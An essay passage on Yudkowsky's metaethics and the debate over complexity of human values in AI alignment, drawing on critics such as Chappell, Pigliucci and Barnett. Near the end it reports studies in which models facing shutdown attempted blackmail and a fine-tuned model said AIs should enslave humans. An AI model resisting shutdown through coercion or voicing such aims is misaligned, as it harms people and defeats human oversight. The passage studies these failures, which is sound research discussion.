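Yudkowsky replies by replacing "good" with the list of things it stands for. If that list is happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on, then "Why is happiness good?" becomes "Why is happiness on the list that includes happiness?" He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, whereas a question like "Why was it right to press the button?" resembles asking why 2 + 2 = 4 and has an informative answer. In his view, "that big function" and "right" refer to the same computation, but people can't see this because they can't read out what either phrase refers to.

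The reply explains well why every short definition of "good" fails. Any one part of the function can be outweighed by another. Yudkowsky, for example, judges that pulling the child off the tracks would be wrong if it left everyone on Earth unable to love. So a person who hears "good means pleasant" or "good means alive" can always think of a case where the definition gives the wrong answer. But the reply doesn't show that the complete function would be right, because someone with a different theory could also say that the question about theirs only feels open. Moore's argument is inconclusive for the same reason, since people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O even though it is.

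### Chappell's reading

Two and a half years later, lukeprog (2011), in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?*, was still asking other LessWrong readers to explain the theory. The philosopher Richard Chappell gave the most popular answer, using an idea Saul Kripke made famous. Suppose detectives introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description picks out the man the name refers to, but it isn't what the name means, since the detectives can sensibly say that Jack the Ripper might have emigrated as a boy and never killed anybody. The name is *rigid*, meaning it refers to the same man even when they talk about how things might have gone.

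Chappell thinks that Yudkowsky uses "right" to mean, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as happiness and freedom. On this reading, the word has that meaning because the speaker values these goods, or would after suitable reflection. The speaker's values determine which goods the word refers to, but they aren't part of what it means.

He illustrates this with a version of himself who has a serial killer's terminal values. The real Chappell can truly say that murder would still be wrong if he had those values. But the killer would speak a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right!" is true. The two would be talking past each other rather than disagreeing, like people who use "bank" for different things.

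Chappell says the theory is better than simple subjectivism because it doesn't imply that changing what people want could make murder right. He then raises three objections.

#### Disagreement

Chappell thinks people can disagree about morality even when their basic values differ, and that Yudkowsky's theory makes such disagreement impossible. He raised the problem in 2008. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, and each is talking about their own standards, it is unclear what they are disagreeing about.

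Yudkowsky answered on 10 August 2008, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Chappell had supposed that Bob's morality does prohibit abortion, and Yudkowsky objected that Bob doesn't know this. As an analogy, he used a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, which has only six states and two symbols but writes so many 1s that their count has 1,440 digits. Somebody could know all the machine's rules and have no idea what it will do. Bob may be wrong about what a fetus can feel, he may have defined "person" while confused about consciousness, or his Christian upbringing may still be influencing his judgment although he believes he has set it aside.

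So Sally can tell Bob that he is mistaken. They both assume that most humans, including the two of them, would reach the same moral conclusions if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. If that is true, they really disagree and at least one of them is wrong. Otherwise, they only *think* they disagree. Yudkowsky accepts that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do not really disagree, but he thinks this is an extreme conclusion to draw about another human being.

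Chappell answered in the comments that he had meant to stipulate what Bob's morality prohibits. He insisted that Bob and Sally could still disagree, even if neither would ever listen to reason, because morality involves standards shared by all fully reasonable agents. He also imagined a Bob so illogical that only brain surgery could change his mind, and doubted that Yudkowsky could call this Bob mistaken.

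Yudkowsky's answer covers most real arguments if humans are as alike as he believes, but that belief is a guess about psychology. One reader, who said his highest goal was his own happiness, reported that several of his long moral conversations had ended with both sides deciding their premises were too far apart. More discussion might have helped them agree.

#### Infallibility

On Chappell's reading, Anna can know without investigation that her most basic values are right, just from how the word "right" gets its meaning. He finds this implausible. A commenter, komponisto, replied that people are often wrong about what their basic values are. Another, Matt_Simpson, added that this uncertainty makes people seem to disagree more deeply than they do.

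Yudkowsky's own example fits that reply. A man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that no general rule requires people to obey their intuitions, and gives an ordinary argument: such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. The man may discover that nothing else he values supports his disgust.

But Chappell had already granted that people can be mistaken about what they value. He was objecting to the guarantee that those values, whatever they turn out to be, are right. A defender could say that the guarantee is trivial, like the truth of "I am here now", which doesn't tell a lost person where they are. But people do seem able to wonder whether even their most carefully considered values are good. If the theory is correct, people who wonder this are either confused or really wondering whether they have considered those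 values carefully enough.

#### Preferences

Chappell's last objection is that an objective theory shouldn't let preferences decide even what "right" refers to. Komponisto replied that nothing else could decide this, because minds like ours are the only place in the universe where information about morality exists. Chappell wrote that saying morality exists "as a computation" is a lot like saying the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother", and he thought Komponisto's reply was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory.

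### Morality as logic

Yudkowsky tried again on 10 December 2012, in *By Which It May Be Judged*. He returns to the pie and treats fairness as a logical function that takes the situation as input and outputs a third for each person. Defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would again be circular. People need something like axioms to identify fairness as their subject before they can discuss it, just as they do with numbers.

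People may then disagree about fairness for several reasons. They may have worked out the consequences wrongly, for example by dividing the pie equally when there is only enough to keep one of the three alive and they should have drawn lots. They may have the facts wrong and think there are two pies. Or they may have attached the word "fair" to different functions, in which case, Yudkowsky says, they simply want different things. Chappell had complained about this. Yudkowsky doubts, though, that "rigid designation" describes his view, since he cares about fairness itself and not about which word people use for it.

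His main argument is that nobody thinks rewriting the stone tablet, or changing any other physical object, could make it good to kill babies, so what is right must be a logical matter and not a physical one. Similarly, if you have a heap of two apples and a heap of three, you can multiply the numbers and get 6, although there is no 6 on the table. This view reassures people who fear that justice can't exist in a universe of atoms, but the argument for it is incomplete. Many realists also think that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, but don't think this makes them truths of logic.

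The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie and the tablet but objected to the claim that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics supplies the axiom that life is better than paperclips. He thinks it comes from the biology of conscious social animals. A commenter suggested that the two men hardly disagreed, since Yudkowsky would accept that biology explains why humans care about this logical function and not about paperclips. Pigliucci answered that if so, Yudkowsky should stop saying "all the way down".

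Biology explains why humans can count, but it doesn't make 2 + 3 equal 5, and Yudkowsky can likewise say that biology doesn't make kindness right. But Pigliucci is correct that logic doesn't determine which function "right" refers to. Any number of functions are consistent, and only facts about humans explain why the word refers to this one.

Wei Dai had raised a different problem in *Morality Isn't Logical*, posted that December. He argued that mathematicians can reliably check a proof, while moral philosophers have nothing comparable. He also suspected Yudkowsky of assuming, as Subhan's account of moral progress had to, that the order in which people hear the arguments doesn't matter. Pigliucci replied that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, which also lack mathematical proofs. That is fair, but it doesn't address the order of the arguments. If the order matters, Anna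 has many possible sets of final values, and the theory doesn't determine which set her word "right" refers to. This seems more damaging than anything in Chappell's list, because it would be a problem even if all humans were exactly alike.

### Realist or relativist?

LessWrong's page on metaethics compares Yudkowsky's view to the moral functionalism of the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from folk morality, the many beliefs people already have about right and wrong. Some of these beliefs link ordinary facts to moral ones (killing is typically wrong). Others link moral facts to each other, or link moral judgments to action (people who decide they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians). On their view, moral words get their meaning from their places in this network of beliefs.

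The definition looks circular, since the network is full of moral words, but there is a standard way to remove them. Write out the whole theory as T, replace each moral word in it with a variable, and let xᵢ be the variable that replaces "right". Then:

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true.

For Jackson and Pettit, an act is right if it has the property that does what folk morality says rightness does. They expect folk morality to improve as people remove its inconsistencies, and they take the meanings of moral terms from this "mature" version. Like Yudkowsky, they define "right" by a large, unwritten body of beliefs, corrected by arguments that are still unfinished. But folk morality is a public theory that speakers learn from each other, while Yudkowsky starts from a computation in each speaker's brain. Jackson and Pettit also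 build in a connection between moral judgment and motivation, which Yudkowsky mostly leaves out.

Jackson and Pettit also face Chappell's worry about disagreement. They hope that people will converge on one mature morality, but admit that there may turn out to be several, in which case some moral disputes would be merely verbal. They call this a cost, but add that every theory has to allow for it, because it is always an open question whether two people mean the same thing by a word.

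Jackson and Pettit also have an answer to the tooth fairy comparison. When physicists found that they could split atoms, people dropped the requirement that atoms be unsplittable rather than concluding that atoms don't exist. Jackson and Pettit would make similar adjustments to the meanings of moral words if they had to. A morality that can't persuade every mind could be like an atom that can be split, or like a tooth fairy who is really your mother. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the original idea people are willing to give up, and they differ on that.

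This is largely why readers disagree about what to call Yudkowsky's view. For Jackson and Pettit, a realist is anyone who thinks that moral words refer to properties and that some acts really have them, which would include Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2012 that his position is "not moral anti-realism". LessWrong's page nevertheless says that he is not a moral realist, as would Chappell, who wants standards that apply to every reasonable agent whatever it values.

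Some readers call Yudkowsky a relativist. He has rejected the label, because a relativist would have to say that if humans wanted to eat babies, eating babies would be right. He thinks it would still be wrong, because babies should live whatever humans want. His critics reply that he merely says "morality" where a relativist would say "the morality that humans in fact have". Both descriptions fit the theory. Yudkowsky can say that the Space Cannibals do something terribly wrong when they slit human throats, but he can't say that they have made a mistake about morality, because on his theory they were never thinking about morality.

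## From the questions to the complexity of value

Near the end of *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky explains why he cares about metaethics. He calls himself a Friendly AI programmer, and says he has to make a physical system outside himself do what is right. "Moral Complexities" doesn't mention AI, but two of its questions matter a lot to anyone with that job. One asks why morality looks so much like godshatter, and the other asks what would stop somebody from building a mind that judges morality differently. Over the next few years he used his answers in an argument about powerful AI, which goes roughly like this:

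1. Humans value many separate things for their own sake, and no short rule captures them all.
2. A mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't give an AI human values.
3. A powerful AI whose goals leave out even one important human value could produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it.
4. So anyone who builds a powerful AI has to put human values into it on purpose, and can't do this by writing down a short rule.

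### Smiles and tanks

The obvious alternative to giving the machine a rule is to give it examples. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (24 August 2008), attacked a proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would not make a mistake that any human can avoid. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth.

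Yudkowsky replies that telling a smiley face from a person is easy, and that the hard part is knowing which differences matter. He illustrates this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 50 photos of forest alone. The network classified another 100 photos perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky admits that the story may not be true. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, quote a version in which the tank photos were the sunny ones.

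He also has a mathematical argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. If a trainer labels n different images, 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts still agree with every label. Which of these the learner adopts depends on its "inductive bias", its tendency to favour some concepts over others. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to a child learning what a smile is. It shows that any learner needs the right bias, without showing that a machine will lack it.

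Yudkowsky expects the wrong one because people use all their values to draw the boundaries of such concepts, often without noticing. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine shown pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether switching off the life support was murder, because nobody there had to consider the question.

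The post ends with a different problem, which would arise even if Hibbard's machine learned exactly what counts as a human smile. Yudkowsky thinks the machine would behave well while it was weak, but once powerful enough, it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies.

### Is there no short rule?

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* gives an evolutionary reason to expect humans to have many values. An animal that wanted only to spread its genes would need to know what spreads them, and biologists have worked much of that out only in the last century. An animal with separate desires for things like food and sex can spread its genes without that knowledge.

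In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky adds the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Reducing the list to happiness would leave out things like freedom, even though freedom often makes people happier. A powerful machine that maximized only happiness would have no reason to promote freedom, because it could make a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness. Yudkowsky contrasts value with factual reasoning, which he thinks does have a simple core. Humans evolved to answer questions about fruit and snakes, and the same abilities later led them to general relativity. He doesn't expect a machine that has learned to handle a few moral problems to generalize in the same way.

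His other argument is about compression, and he says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes could be compressed to 990 bytes. This greatly understates his case, because 10 bytes are 80 bits, so the fraction is about 1 in 2^80, or one in a trillion trillion. But that figure applies to strings picked at random, and human values didn't arise that way. Yudkowsky grants that a tiny program might find them by rerunning evolution until something like humanity appeared, though this would take an absurd amount of computing power and cause an absurd amount of suffering. His claim is therefore only that there is no short rule a builder could actually use, and that is enough for his argument.

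Muehlhauser and Helm test some famous short rules on an imaginary "Golem Genie", which is immensely powerful and takes every instruction literally. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone, and if told to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. This is good evidence against those rules, though Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't test every moral theory this way.

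Muehlhauser and Helm then cite psychology experiments. In one, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They handed each man his chosen photo and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped the photos. Very few of the men noticed. Some of those who didn't said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite findings that a faint bad smell, or just feeling clean, changes people's moral judgments. Those findings are less secure. In 2014, other psychologists repeated a well-known cleanliness experiment with many more participants and found no effect.

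According to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, primates have at least two systems for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other plans towards goals. Brains also seem to value things relative to a reference point, which can shift depending on, for example, whether a person already owns the object.

All this is stronger evidence that people can't write down their values than that they have many. Someone who wanted only pleasure might also be bad at explaining their choices. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the planning system may contain a consistent set of values that habit obscures, which would make the builder's job easier than it looks.

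### Intelligence without human values

The Space Cannibals and the paperclip maximizer both illustrate what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. If that is true, a paperclip maximizer could fully understand that humans hate what it is doing and still carry on.

This doesn't show what goals a real AI is likely to have. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a random artificial mind would be very unlikely to maximise human values, but engineers don't pick minds at random. They choose the training data and change the system when they dislike the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's distrust of both nature and bare intelligence "deep atheism", and separates two questions that it mixes together. The first is whether the world could turn out to be horrible, and anyone who thinks carefully has to admit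 that it could. The second is how far to trust a particular parent, institution or natural process, which depends on evidence. How far to trust a particular way of training an AI must depend on evidence too.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, grants that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share our goals. But he argues that a machine that has to *learn* complicated goals must also reason about them. He thinks it would see no sharp line between its own goals and other people's, so its reasoning might become ethical without anyone arranging it. This could help with a machine that is still working out its goals, but a paperclip maximizer's goal is already settled.

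### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morals. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the *feelings* of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible.

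He expects some readers to call this provincial, and replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that there will be variety only if somebody wants it, because he thinks most possible minds would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and then repeat the best thing they had found.

Yudkowsky brought the argument to an academic audience in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. The title of the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, states the thesis. He calls Friendly AI a solvable problem, though not a simple one, and recommends that the machine learn human values in detail and then reflect on them. One LessWrong reader objected that a machine that explored only for practical reasons would still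 be busy for as long as it took to spread through a galaxy, which is a very long time. Such exploration would keep the future varied for a while, but it wouldn't make anybody enjoy that future. Another critic said Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because even Hibbard had complicated goals in mind when he talked about happiness.

A better objection is that all three imaginary minds lack one value completely. Yudkowsky later suggested that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. That is plausible if the missing 50 bytes are the part about consciousness. But a machine that learns from examples may get everything slightly wrong, and it is much less clear that this would be a disaster. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a similar point in 2019 about computer-generated faces. Faces are complicated, and small mistakes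 can make them look wrong, yet programs had learned to produce convincing ones.

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that a powerful AI would search for whatever scored highest by its own standard, rather than produce typical examples. If that standard were slightly wrong, the highest-scoring result might be something very strange. So the danger depends on how hard the machine optimises as well as on how well it has learned.

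Wei Dai points out in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) that even an AI with all our values might create a simple future. This could happen if most human wants are easy to satisfy and one has no limit, because nearly everything would eventually go toward satisfying that one. A monotonous universe therefore wouldn't prove that the AI's builders had left out some of our values.

### Letting the machine work it out

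*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already suggested that the AI should work out what humanity *would* want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, so that nobody has to write the values down. The simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would not simply hand him box A.

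Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but really he hates Steve. He wishes he were free of hatred. The AI would work out that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea, so it would not count killing Steve as something Fred wants.

The AI would do this for everyone and act only where the results agree. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent it. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. If there is too much of either, the AI must not guess and should call a programmer or shut itself down.

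A commenter on "The Meaning of Right" doubted that even one person's values would extrapolate coherently, since they are godshatter and not arithmetic. The result might depend on whether the person had just had coffee, or on the order of the arguments, which also worried Wei Dai. Reflection could have several stable endpoints, or none. Ten years later, someone replied with a procedure that would at least produce an answer. A thousand copies of one thoughtful person would live comfortably together and talk until a large majority agreed on a plan. But a thousand copies of someone else might well agree on a different plan.

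Carlsmith gives a deeper reason to expect this. He argues that people who ask what they would want "on reflection" treat themselves as already finished, when reflection is partly *choosing* what to be. If he is right, two people could start with the same values, make no mistakes and end up with different values. He also applies the fragility argument to humans. If a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future, a small difference between two people's extrapolated values might make each one's ideal future worthless to the other. Yudkowsky relies here on the similarity of human brains, but he has to explain why that similarity is close enough if 95% of a definition of value is not.

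The blogger Scott Alexander compared moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate at the end. The theories agree about the cases people meet in ordinary life, but diverge once somebody has the power to redesign the world. Defenders of extrapolation expect people to agree about the most important questions, such as whether to enslave anyone, and to agree less about ice cream, where people can choose for themselves. That seems right about both examples, but it leaves out important questions that can't be left to personal taste, such as how many people there should be.

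Muehlhauser and Helm hope that reflection will also make values simpler. A reader quoted in *What's wrong with simplicity of value* doubts this, and asks whether anyone would give up boredom or sympathy after thinking about it. Even if people did agree on values, they might not act on them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the research organisation Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good *and* be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a dictator might bring about a very good future.

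### What language models know

Hibbard's side of the dispute began to look better once language models could discuss ethics. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* had already asked how an AI could be too clever to stop and still mistake smiley faces for human happiness. In the 2020s, one critic of "Magical Categories" tested the smiley-face case on a language model, which got it right. A defender of the post replied that a model trained to give answers that people rate highly would of course say what people want to hear. The defender conceded quite a lot with this reply, because a model can't predict what people will approve of unless it has learned something about their values.

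In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Since anyone could ask the model for its judgment, he concluded that AI builders now had a usable statement of human values, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be much harder to get. Barnett didn't think this solved the whole problem, because an AI might have good judgment but not act on it. People also still had no short rule that captured human values, because GPT-4 stores what it knows in a vast collection of numbers that nobody can read.

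Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's picture of the world, and that he had always been talking about preferences. He wrote that knowledge of human values helps, but only in the way that good ball bearings would help somebody build a perpetual motion machine.

"Magical Categories" gives each of them some support. Yudkowsky wrote there that the real problem of Friendly AI was communicating the boundaries of words like "good", and language models have made that far easier. But Hibbard's final machine understands smiles perfectly and still does something monstrous. Still, Barnett is right about an important change. Yudkowsky's circle used to warn that builders couldn't ask a superintelligence how to make it safe, because they would have to make it safe first. Builders can now ask a model that understands human values without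 being superintelligent, and use its answers to train the next one.

Experiments from 2025 show that Yudkowsky's distinction matters in practice. The AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before attempting it, so recognizing the moral rule wasn't enough to stop them. The researchers had designed the test to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

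Another result from that year does not clearly favour either side. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and said that AIs should enslave humans. If its good behaviour had consisted of many independent parts, damage to one should not have affected the others. So good behaviour in these models may have something like the common core that Yudkowsky says values lack. That would make it easier to teach, but also easier to lose all at once, even in a model that presumably still knew what people consider harmful.
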